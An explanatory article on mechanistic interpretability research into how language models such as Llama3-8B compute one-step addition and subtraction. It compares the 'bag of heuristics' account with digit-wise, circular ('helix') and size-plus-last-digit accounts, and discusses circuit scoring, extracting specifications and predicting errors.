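# Heuristic circuits in language-model arithmetic: predicting errors and extracting reusable specifications

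## What are circuits, heuristics and specifications?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining and altering its internal parts. Much of its work on language models concerns circuits, which are small subsets of a model's parts that researchers think are responsible for one task, such as making a verb agree with its subject or subtracting one number from another. Arithmetic is convenient to study because nobody disputes the right answer and people know several different ways of reaching it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. They concluded that these models solve short arithmetic problems with many narrow rules, each of which works for a limited pattern of numbers. A heuristic is a rule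 that usually helps but isn't guaranteed to work, and they called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

If that account is right, narrow rules should fail in recognisable ways, especially on numbers unlike those in the training data. It would also be uncertain whether anyone could turn such a circuit into a specification, which is a statement precise enough to check and reuse.

### From "226 - 68 =" to an answer

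The models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be words, pieces of words or numbers. In Llama3-8B, the eight-billion-parameter model from Meta on which Nikankin and colleagues concentrate, every whole number from 0 to 1,000 is a single token. The prompt "226 - 68 =" therefore has four tokens, and the answer, 158, is one more. The model has to produce it in one step, with nowhere to note down a borrowed ten. (Systems that write out their working, or that hand the sum to a calculator, spread the job over many steps, and a circuit for the single step sets no limit on what they can do.)

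The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the path of these vectors through the network as a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Both read from the stream and add their result back into it, so that at any token position

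stream after layer *i* = stream before layer *i* + attention output + MLP output.

Attention blocks consist of heads, which move information from one token position to another. The sum depends on this because the model predicts the answer at the last position, the equals sign, whose vector initially contains no information about 226 or 68. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found one head that copies information to the last position from the first number, one from the operator and one from the second number.

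The MLPs then work on each position separately. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed a way of reading them that the arithmetic studies adopt. Each neuron has a "key", which detects a pattern in the incoming vector, and a "value", a vector that the neuron writes to the output in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. The MLP's output is the weighted sum

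output = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *h* is a neuron's activation and *v* its value vector. One neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B, for example, is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its value vector favours the number tokens in that range. It is a heuristic neuron. Others respond to a single operand and pass the pattern on to later layers without favouring an answer themselves.

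After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the equals sign into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token.

An invented example shows how coarse rules can add up to an exact answer. Suppose that one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 1 to every number ending in 8, and another adds 1 to every number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 gets all three increases. Its closest competitors, including 168 and 178, get two. The margin is the gap between an answer's logit and that of its strongest competitor, which here is 1. If the remainder neuron does not activate, 158, 168 and 178 tie, so the margin is zero and a wrong answer will be off by 10 or 20.

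### Three ways to subtract

Column subtraction is a general algorithm. To calculate 226 − 68, a child who has learned it takes 8 from 16, notes the borrowed ten, takes 6 from 11, and arrives at 158. Repeating the same few steps also works for twenty-digit numbers, and a wrong answer means the child made an error in one of the steps.

A stored table needs no calculation steps. A table of every subtraction between whole numbers from 0 to 300, leaving out negative results, would hold 45,451 entries. It would answer all of these correctly but would have no entry for 301 - 68.

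Overlapping narrow rules lie between the two. They need far less storage than a table, because a rule about results between 150 and 180 applies to thousands of sums, and they can give correct answers to sums that never occurred in training. On an unfamiliar input, some of the rules still fire, but they may be the wrong ones or fire too weakly. The model produces a number either way, and the output doesn't show whether the right rules fired strongly enough.

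The boundaries between tables, heuristics and algorithms are not sharp. A table is the extreme case in which each rule covers one sum, and a set of rules that tracked every digit and borrow in the right order would amount to an algorithm. Determining which description fits a given model therefore requires examining its internals.

### How researchers find a circuit and score it

There is no single agreed test for what counts as a circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. It adds that the result varies with how one draws the network's graph, selects its parts and measures success. The number of components depends greatly on the size of the parts. The five models compared in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*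 (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLPs, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts single MLP neurons.

The basic tool for finding a circuit is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. The researcher records the model's activations on "226 - 68 =" and then on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". In the third run, the researcher gives the model "226 - 68 =" again but replaces one component's activation with its value from the other prompt. If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the component carries information that the answer depends on. The researcher can also do the reverse, inserting one component's activation from "226 - 68 =" into a run on "21 + 17 =" to see whether the probability of 158 rises. Patching every component separately is slow, so large studies usually use gradients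 to estimate the effects of all components at once.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on some other input. Zero is the simplest choice, but it can put the rest of the network in a state that never arises in normal use. Makou and colleagues note that the choice of replacement value can change which circuit researchers find, even for the same model and task.

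To score a circuit, one ablates everything outside it and measures how much of the model's performance remains. The usual measure is faithfulness:

F = (circuit score − empty score) / (model score − empty score)

The model score comes from the intact network, the circuit score from the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the empty score from the network with every component ablated. In the arithmetic work, the score is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. If the intact model answers a prompt correctly, the model score is therefore 1.0. For example, if the empty score is 0.40 and the circuit score is 0.94, then F = (0.94 − 0.40) / (1.0 − 0.40) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90.

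In this example, a score of 0.94 means that some other token has a higher logit than 158, so the circuit on its own gets the sum wrong. The logit ratio is a proxy for accuracy, and an average over many prompts can hide failures on single ones. This will matter for errors, because an answer is correct only if it is exact.

Two faithfulness figures may also come from different tests. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) applies the same formula to arithmetic neurons in the later layers. It leaves all attention heads and all MLP neurons before layer 16 intact when scoring the circuit, but ablates every head and every neuron to get the empty score. Some of the performance that the circuit appears to recover may therefore come from the components left intact.

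Faithfulness measures what a circuit can do by itself. Even a perfect score does not show how much the intact model relies on the circuit, since other components may compensate once it is removed (*Slaying the Hydra*, 2026). The complementary test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the normalised result completeness. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

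### What a specification adds

A specification is a precise statement of what a system does, or must do, on a defined set of inputs, called the specification's domain of validity.

In ordinary software, for example, a calendar program might contain a function that takes a year and returns whether February has 29 days. The requirement is the Gregorian rule: years divisible by four are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. A programmer who remembers only the first half of the rule writes a function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four. Testing means running the function on chosen years and comparing the results with the rule. The function passes on 2000, 2023 and 2024 but fails on 1900 and 2100, which a set of recent dates would not include. Formal verification covers every year in the domain by using a program called a solver, which searches for a year on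 which the function and the rule disagree. The solver either proves that none exists or returns one, such as 2100.

The shortened rule is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, but not for the calendar as a whole. It is a sound and convenient specification when those dates are stated. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) states the same principle, "The domain is part of the claim," and uses a solver to check small circuits against symbolic programs.

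Addition has its own rare cases, such as 12345 + 87655, where a carry starts in the units and runs through every column because each of the other columns adds up to nine. About one in 22,000 of the ten billion pairs of numbers with up to five digits behaves like this, so a random test of 10,000 pairs is more likely than not to contain none of them. A proof would cover these cases, but it requires a lot of resources. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reviews the field and reports that the methods that give formal guarantees about networks or their circuits still work only on small models.

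*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker standard. It counts a readable program as a valid account of a network if the two agree with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution, in the intermediate steps as well as in the final output. One can estimate ε by sampling. This amounts to testing with an explicit error rate, which applies only to inputs from that distribution.

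In arithmetic, it is easy to confuse what a system does with what it must do. The requirement for subtraction fits on one line and can be written without examining a circuit. A statement extracted from a circuit is useful for describing what this particular model does, including where it departs from the requirement.

A specification is reusable if it holds for queries other than those it came from. If a researcher derives it from a hundred subtractions, it should cover other subtractions in its domain. The researcher should also state whether that domain includes four-digit numbers or sums written in words. In a more literal sense, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reuses weights. It inserts an addition circuit into a new model, which after further training uses the circuit for subtraction as well.

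### From similar queries to a checked statement

Put together, these ideas suggest a procedure for getting a specification out of a model:

1. Gather similar queries, for example a few hundred subtractions.
2. Find the circuit for each query.
3. Keep what the circuits share.
4. Translate the shared circuit into a readable statement with a stated domain.
5. Check the statement, and reuse it on new queries in that domain.

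The first two steps are now routine. Li and Subramani ran them on 1,000 examples for each of six tasks, including addition. If the model used a single general algorithm, the remaining steps would follow fairly naturally, because every subtraction would use the same mechanism and one description would cover them all. The process breaks down at the third step if the model uses a patchwork of rules instead.

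The circuits for 226 - 68 and 941 - 17 may well use the same heads to copy the numbers to the last position, but a neuron for results between 150 and 180 has no part in the second subtraction. Keeping only what the two circuits share would therefore discard the rules that determine the answer. How much circuits overlap depends on the size of the parts being compared. Li and Subramani kept the parts that occur in at least half of a task's circuits. For heads and whole MLPs, this shared set covered 78 or 89 per cent of a typical example's circuit, depending on the method of attribution. For single neurons, it covered 4 or 5 per cent. The shared heads and MLPs also recur across unrelated tasks, so finding them tells us little about subtraction in particular. These figures are for six tasks together, and arithmetic might be above or below the median.

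One could keep everything that any of the circuits uses, but the fourth step then becomes the obstacle. Nikankin and colleagues work with 3,200 important neurons for each operator in Llama3-8B. A list of 3,200 rules with their strengths is shorter than a table of 45,451 subtractions, but still too long for a person to take in. Grouping the neurons by type of rule would shorten the list but lose detail that may matter when a margin is close.

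The fifth step is harder still, because the domain of validity cannot be determined from any single rule. Whether the model answers 158 depends on the sum of many small contributions, and a rule that is correct wherever it fires can still belong to a set that gives the wrong answer. Checking each rule separately would therefore not establish where the whole set can be trusted. A partial rule can be a good specification once its limits are known, as with the leap-year function, which works between two dates. For a bag of heuristics, the limits might be a simple range of operands, or the failures might be so scattered that the shortest way to describe them is to list them.

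## How do language models compute sums in a single step?

Nikankin and colleagues found the bag of heuristics by narrowing their search from layers and attention heads to single neurons. They studied Llama3-8B, the larger Llama3-70B, and two older open-weight models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Every prompt took the form "226 - 68 =", with no worked examples before it. Both operands were between 0 and 300, and the answer, like the operands, had to be a single token.

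The analysis covers only problems that the model answers correctly, because its aim was to find the parts of the model responsible for correct answers. This excludes few problems for Llama3-8B, which gets 97 per cent of the additions and 96 per cent of the subtractions right. Pythia-6.9B gets 30 per cent of the additions and 4 per cent of the subtractions right, and GPT-J gets 23 and 9 per cent. A subtraction circuit in either of these older models therefore accounts for only a small minority of the model's subtraction answers, and the case for the bag of heuristics depends mostly on the two Llama models.

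### Where the answer appears

The search began with activation patching of every attention head and every MLP at each token position. The researchers measured how far each swap moved the probabilities of the two prompts' answers:

effect = ½ × [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

*r* is the right answer, *r*′ is the answer to the other prompt, P is a probability before the swap, and P\* is the probability after it. If a swap cuts the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, both terms equal 2, and so does the effect.

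In Llama3-8B, most MLPs but very few attention heads mattered. With all the MLPs included, six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed twenty. The resulting circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

MLPs at different depths do different work. The first-layer MLP processes each number separately, before any important attention head has moved information between them. Some of its neurons detect simple properties of a number. In "226 - 68 =", for instance, one neuron responds to 226 because it is above 100, and another responds to 68 because it ends in 8.

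To find where the answer first appears, Nikankin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's internal vectors, for every layer and token position. Each probe chose among 1,000 possible answers. The probes recovered the answer reliably only at the equals sign, and only from about layer 16 of the model's 32 layers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* found the answer at the same depth when the sum was written as Python code or as a word problem. A successful probe shows that the answer is available at that point, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. However, the important heads have done nearly all their copying by layer 16, at least outside multiplication, so the later MLPs are the obvious place to look for the calculation.

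Each MLP in Llama3-8B has 14,336 neurons. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time and ranked them by effect, separately for each operator because many neurons matter for one operator and not for another. In the later layers, they replaced the activations of low-ranking neurons with their averages. Keeping the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.4 per cent, was enough for high faithfulness. They then tried to identify the rules of these top neurons, which total 3,200 per operator across 16 layers.

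### From neurons to rules

A neuron's activation is easy to plot by running the model on every pair of numbers and colouring each cell of a grid by how strongly the neuron responds. To interpret what the neuron writes to the residual stream, the researchers used the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it were the model's final one and converts it into a score for each token.

Some neurons favour the matching answers directly, like the layer 24 neuron for results between 150 and 180. Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics. Indirect heuristics respond to a single operand, and the tokens they favour often have nothing to do with the answer. One neuron in layer 16 is most active in additions with operands below about 100, yet the tokens it favours most include 922, 169 and 322. Its output makes sense only as information for later layers. The bag of heuristics is therefore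 partly ordered, because some rules supply input to others.

After looking through many activation grids by eye, the researchers settled on five types of rule:

- **Range.** An operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Modulo.** An operand or the result leaves a given remainder. One subtraction neuron responds to results divisible by 8.
- **Pattern.** The digits fit a template, such as a result with 6 in the tens place and 4 in the units.
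- **Identical operands.** The two numbers are equal. In subtraction, a neuron of this type favours 0.
- **Multi-result.** The neuron favours two to four unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. This type applies only to division and is close to being a scrap of a stored table.

A program then compared every neuron with every rule. For a direct rule such as "the result is between 150 and 180", it works as follows:

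1. Record the neuron's activation on every pair of operands.
2. Multiply each activation by the score that the neuron's value vector gives to the right answer for that pair. (For indirect rules, the program skips this step.)
3. Count the pairs that the rule covers. For this one there are 4,216, out of the 45,451 possible subtractions.
4. Take the same number of pairs from the top of the neuron's own ranking.
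5. Work out what share of those pairs the rule covers. If it is at least 0.6, the neuron counts as implementing the rule.

The neuron would pass if at least 2,530 of its 4,216 strongest responses were to subtractions with a result in that range. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator implement at least one of the rules. The other 9 per cent, nearly 300 neurons per operator, matter just as much to the calculation, but the researchers found no clear pattern in the ones they inspected.

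The 91 per cent figure depends on a threshold of 0.6, which is strict for narrow rules and lenient for broad ones. "The first number is even" covers about half of all sums, so a neuron whose activity is unrelated to parity would score around 0.5 by chance and need only a slight bias to pass. Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what each neuron does, and they chose the threshold by estimating by hand how many false matches and missed matches each candidate produced.

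The labels can also be approximate even when a neuron's behaviour is clear. The ten numbers that one addition neuron in layer 31 favours most are 250 to 259. Its labels include "result from 240 to 270", "result from 250 to 300" and "5 in the tens place", which are all broader than what the neuron seems to do. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories and that the model's own abstractions may be different. They also chose the categories after looking at the neurons, so a high match rate is less surprising than it would be for categories fixed in advance. The labels become more convincing if they predict the effects of interfering with the model.

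### Taking rules away

The running example shows what one should expect from such a test. Take three rules for "226 - 68 =":

- the result is between 150 and 180,
- the result ends in 8,
- the result is between 140 and 165.

Only 158 satisfies all three. This set is partly constructed. The first rule belongs to the layer 24 neuron, but the other two are inventions in the style of the range and pattern types. (The classification program doesn't even try intervals of 25, and would probably file such a neuron under 140 to 170.)

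Suppose again that each rule adds 1 to the logits of the answers it covers. Without the first rule, 148 ties with 158, and without the third, 168 and 178 tie with 158. Without the last-digit rule, all sixteen numbers from 150 to 165 tie. Now add a fourth rule, for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. With this rule, 158 still wins if one of the two range rules is removed. The last-digit rule is still needed, because without it 152, 155, 158, 161 and 164 tie. Removing a rule that contributes to an answer may therefore leave the answer unchanged, if other rules exclude the same competitors.

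Nikankin and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind. In one, they set all the neurons of one heuristic at a time to zero and tested the model on 100 sums to which the heuristic applies and 100 to which it doesn't, all of which the model had answered correctly. Accuracy on the relevant sums fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95 per cent, and it generally fell less on the others. The model thus still answered about two thirds of the relevant sums correctly. The researchers give two reasons. Some neurons don't respond to all the sums their label covers, so setting them to zero has little effect on the sums they miss. Each sum also depends on several types of rule at once, as in the example with four.

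In the other experiment, the researchers listed the heuristics that should apply to each prompt, given the operands and the correct answer, and removed the neurons that best matched them. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those whose heuristics did not apply. Accuracy fell much further when they removed the relevant neurons, in both Llama models and the two older models. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

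The knockout results are good evidence that the labels carry real information, because someone who knows only the sum and the labels can pick out neurons that the model needs for that sum. They are weaker evidence that the model has no procedure, because neurons can be necessary to a procedure as well as to a patchwork of heuristics. A model that worked out the last digit of every answer in an orderly way would presumably have neurons for results ending in 8, and removing them would damage 226 - 68 but not 226 - 69.

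Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at intervals during training, from step 23,000 to the end at step 143,000. The heuristic neurons accumulated gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that remain in the finished model accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution. The researchers conclude from this that a separate, algorithmic mechanism is unlikely to have existed alongside the heuristics. However, Pythia-6.9B still gets 70 per cent of the additions wrong when training ends, so it is an unpromising model in which to look for one.

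### One digit at a time

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) studied some of the same models and found more order. In *Modular Arithmetic*, they argue that language models compute the units, tens and hundreds of an answer in parallel, with largely separate groups of neurons. They built on earlier work in which probes recovered a number's individual digits from a model's internal vectors more successfully than its whole value.

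To find the groups of neurons, the researchers gave Llama3-8B sums with three-digit numbers and calculated a Fisher score for each neuron, which measures how well its activation distinguishes one pair of digits in a column from another. For example, a neuron scores high for the units if it responds similarly to every sum with 7 + 1 in the units column and differently to sums with other digits there.

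They then tested the groups by swapping activations between sums. For example, 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. If the units group works separately, inserting its activations from the second sum into the first should change 578 to 573. For addition in Llama3-8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended hybrid answer in 51 per cent of cases for the units, 33 per cent for the tens and 68.5 per cent for the hundreds. In Llama3-70B, the rates were 24, 15 and 33.5 per cent.

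When a swap changed the answer, it usually changed the right digit, which would be hard to explain if the neurons were not organised by digit. But the separation is far from clean. Swapping the units group in Llama3-8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. Of these, 31 went to the intended hybrid, 18 to other combinations of the two answers' digits, and 30 to numbers that do not combine the two answers. The groups are also very large, together containing an average of 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in a layer, compared with the 1.4 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. A Fisher score shows that a neuron's activity varies with a digit, which is a much easier condition to meet than influencing the answer.

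Carrying is a more serious difficulty. In their main experiments, Baeumel and colleagues used only sums without carries or borrows, so each digit of the answer depends on one column alone. The running example requires borrowing, and subtracting each column separately would give 268, which is wrong. To test how the model handles carries, they inserted the units activations from 347 + 415, which carries a ten, into 347 + 231. If the units group represented the carry, the answer should have become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more. They infer that a separate mechanism handles carries, but they do not identify it, so their account of addition lacks the step that connects the columns.

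Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to models that split numbers into single digits. Llama3-8B has to produce "578" all at once, but Google's Gemma 2 9B, which does split numbers this way, writes the 5 first and can leave the rest for later steps. Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds group in Gemma at that first step, a tens group that mostly disappears after a few layers, and no units group. Gemma has an easier problem at each step than Llama, and a catalogue of Llama's rules for whole three-digit answers would be of little use for Gemma.

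### Numbers on circles

Some language models use an orderly method other than column arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that these models represent a number *a* approximately as a combination of nine quantities: *a* itself, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The cosine and sine for a given period place the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock. Counting upwards moves the hand round the period-10 circle once every ten numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the representation a helix because it combines these circles with a straight line, along which *a* increases.

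Adding on a clock means turning one hand by the angle of the other, and subtracting means turning it back. Applied to 226 - 68, the method gives the following positions. (The example lies outside the range that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested and serves only to show the principle.)

| Period | Position of 226 | Position of 68 | Position of the result | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | even numbers |
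| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | numbers ending in 3 or 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 8 | numbers ending in 8 |
| 100 | 26 | 68 | 58 | 58, 158, 258 |

Turning back eight places from 6 on the period-10 circle leads past zero to 8. No separate borrow is needed because the period-100 circle handles the last two digits together. The numbers 58, 158 and 258 share the same position on each circle, so the straight line is needed to tell them apart by their approximate size.

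In principle, the period-100 circle makes the other three redundant. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a 2026 article from the interpretability research company Goodfire, suggests that a model might keep all four because the others help separate numbers that are easily confused. Neighbouring numbers lie very close together on the period-100 circle, so a small error would confuse 157 with 158, but those two are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle.

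Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out the most detailed version of the method in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into scores for the answer tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after a similar method others had found in small networks trained on modular addition.

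The evidence for it comes from replacing parts of the model with the formula. When Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted GPT-J's real vector for a number into a run on a different sum, the logit of the matching answer rose by up to 8.34. Inserting a vector calculated from the fitted helix alone raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical compression with the same number of dimensions and 3.09 for a polynomial formula. They then replaced the inputs of several thousand important neurons with fitted combinations of waves and straight lines, and the model performed roughly 75 per cent as well as it does with the real inputs. This is a more demanding test than a knockout, because a wrong formula would give the neurons wrong information.

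But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the central step, in which the MLPs turn two helices into a third. They suspect that the MLPs use identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they allow that a model might use the Clock and other methods at once. On other tasks in GPT-J, the formula did well on subtracting 23 from a number but did worse than the statistical compression on integer division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5.

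Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does the addition with the same mechanism it uses in other tasks. They traced this mechanism to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. The neurons form separate clusters, each of which computes the sum on a circle of one period. The researchers, most of them at Goodfire, also changed the month the model gives by moving its internal state around the circles, but they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to do it. Goodfire therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

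A model with such a mechanism can still be unreliable. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the same model answered every month question correctly when the two numbers summed to 12 or less, but only 36.3 per cent of a set with sums up to 96. Further training on the task tightened the clusters on the existing circles. An orderly mechanism can evidently be too imprecise to give the right answer, although some of these errors may come from converting a large sum back into a month.

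### A rough size and a last digit

Researchers at Anthropic found a third kind of order in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Baeumel and colleagues summarise the result as two pathways, one that estimates the approximate size of the answer and another that determines its last digit. For 36 + 59, the first pathway produces an estimate near 92. The second retrieves the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

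On 226 - 68, the same strategy would combine an estimate of about 160 with a last digit of 8. The estimate can be rough, since anything from 154 to 162 leads to 158. The strategy also handles the borrow without a separate step, whereas the digit groups of Baeumel and colleagues don't explain carrying.

This finding comes from a different method than neuron patching. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper that describes the method, replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable component trained to imitate them, then traces the calculation through this substitute one prompt at a time. The result primarily describes the substitute, so researchers have to intervene on the original model to confirm that it works the same way.

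### Are the rules parts of a procedure?

Nikankin and colleagues and their critics agree on more than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models represent numbers with periodic features like those in the helix. They regard these features as one part of a more complicated mechanism, and as a part that many of the heuristics use. Baeumel and colleagues propose that some heuristic neurons are parts of the digit groups they describe. A neuron for even results would belong to the units group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 would belong to the hundreds group.

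They looked at the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for each digit position in each layer from 15 to 24, and many resembled the expected heuristics. They present this as preliminary, and the selection favours their hypothesis because a neuron picked for separating hundreds digits is likely to look like a rule about hundreds digits. Comparing whole groups of neurons is more informative. In layer 18 of Llama3-8B, the units neurons had an average similarity of 0.73 on pairs of sums with the same units problem, where 1 would mean identical patterns of activity, and 0.54 on random pairs. The activity of these neurons therefore depends on the units problem, but also on the rest of the sum.

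The circles explain the rules more naturally. A neuron whose input rises and falls with a period of 10 activates near the top of each wave, so on a grid of sums it appears to follow a rule about last digits. A period of 2 produces a parity rule, and a period of 5 produces a rule about remainders after division by 5. The rules and the periods describe the same neurons, but the description by period is shorter because it covers all the remainders at once.

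Some rules fit less well. The layer 24 neuron for results between 150 and 180 cannot belong to a single digit position, because identifying that range takes both the hundreds digit, to tell 158 from 258, and the tens digit, to tell 158 from 198. It does suit a pathway that estimates size. The subtraction neuron for results divisible by 8 is harder to place. The ten numbers it favours most, among them 192, 384 and 288, are all multiples of 16. They have no digit in common, and none of the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 separates them from other even numbers. The neuron looks like a rule of thumb rather than a step in decimal subtraction, and perhaps it reflects which numbers occur together in the training text, such as the dimensions of digital images.

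For addition and subtraction, the evidence favours treating many of the heuristic neurons as parts of an approximate procedure, and others as belonging to no procedure anyone has identified. The procedure works on several properties of the answer in parallel and finds the number that fits them best, unlike the column method that children learn. The orderly accounts explain much less about multiplication and division. Baeumel and colleagues did not study these operations, and the helix performs worse on them, so the list of heuristics is still the most complete description available.

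These groups studied different sums, which makes their results harder to compare. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and mainly studied Llama3-8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and mainly studied GPT-J. Baeumel and colleagues mainly tested sums of three-digit numbers without carries. A model could add small numbers on circles and use looser rules for large ones, and none of these experiments would detect it.

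The answer determines how short a description of the model can be. If the neurons are parts of a procedure, a few lines could replace the list of 3,200 neurons: find the last digit of the sum, estimate the sum, and take the number nearest the estimate that has that last digit. Single neurons would then matter only as much as single machine instructions do to someone reading a program. But this procedure is always right if the estimate is close enough, and Llama3-8B sometimes makes mistakes. A description of the model would therefore also have to state how precise each part is, for instance how far off the estimate can be and for which numbers. A handful of figures might be enough for this.

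If the neurons do not carry out a procedure, no short summary exists, and the description remains a long list of rules and their strengths. A mixed mechanism would give a short procedure followed by a list of exceptions. Neither the knockout experiments nor the helix fits have measured the length of that list.

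## What errors should a bag of heuristics make?

Column subtraction and a set of overlapping rules both give 158 for 226 - 68, so a right answer is little evidence of which one a model uses. Wrong answers are more informative because each method would lead to certain mistakes. For numbers up to 300, the range Nikankin and colleagues studied, we can work out those mistakes before looking at any model.

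### When one rule fails

In the running example with three rules, losing the 140-165 rule leaves 158 tied with 168 and 178. Small contributions from other neurons then decide which of them the model gives, and a wrong answer will be too large by 10 or 20. Losing the last-digit rule leaves a tie between all the numbers from 150 to 165, so a wrong answer is a near miss, at most 8 too small or 7 too large. (If a rule for even results still fires, 156 and 160 are more likely than 157.)

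The size of an error is therefore a clue to its cause. An answer off by a multiple of ten suggests that the last-digit rules worked and the range rules were too weak, while an answer off by one or two suggests the reverse. An answer like 231 would require both sets of rules to fail at once, which should be rarer.

Rules can also fire weakly. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 probably doesn't switch off abruptly at 180. If its activation tapers towards the ends of the range, it gives 179 less support than 165, and a bag of heuristics should make more errors on sums whose results lie near the edges of its range rules.

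### The dropped borrow

A child who forgets the borrow from the units column subtracts 6 from 12 instead of from 11 in the tens column, and also gets 168. A single answer of 168 is therefore compatible with both accounts, and with the other accounts of how models add and subtract. If separate groups of neurons compute each digit, as Baeumel and colleagues propose, a fault in the tens group could turn the 5 into a 6. If the model places numbers on circles, 158 and 168 have the same positions on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and are only a tenth of a turn apart on the circle with period 100, so 168 is one of the easiest numbers to mistake for 158.

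Interventions can also produce a forgotten carry. The digit swaps by Baeumel and colleagues did this in both the units and tens columns. For example, inserting the tens activations from 347 + 482 into 347 + 231 raised the probability of 528 much more than that of 628, as if the model had added 4 and 8 without carrying the one.

We can distinguish the accounts only by testing many operands. The table compares two faults, a dropped borrow from the units column and a bag of heuristics in which only the last-digit rule and the 150-180 rule fire.

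| Subtraction | Right answer | Error if the units borrow is dropped | Error if only the two rules fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 226 - 68 | 158 | 168 | 168 or 178 |
| 199 - 41 | 158 | none, since nothing is borrowed | 168 or 178 |
| 246 - 68 | 178 | 188 | 158 or 168 |
| 126 - 68 | 58 | 68 | the 150-180 rule does not apply |

The first two subtractions have the same result, but only 226 - 68 requires borrowing. Rules about the result apply equally to both, so if the model gets 226 - 68 wrong much more often than 199 - 41, borrowing is the more likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because the operands differ and some heuristic neurons respond to operands.

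On the third subtraction, the accounts predict errors in different directions. A dropped borrow always makes the answer too large. With a range rule, the direction depends on where the right answer lies in the range. In the range 150-180, 158 is near the bottom, so its competitors are larger, and 178 is near the top, so its competitors are smaller. The fourth subtraction has the same borrows as the first, but its result is in a different range. Someone who forgets one borrow in fifty should get both wrong equally often, while a model with good range rules below 100 and poor ones above 150 should not.

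The prediction that errors cluster at the edges of the heuristics' ranges is hard to test. Llama3-8B has many heuristic neurons with overlapping ranges, and their edges may be spread so evenly that no clusters appear. A researcher would also have to measure the edges before looking for errors there, because otherwise one could invent a bag of heuristics to fit almost any uneven pattern of mistakes.

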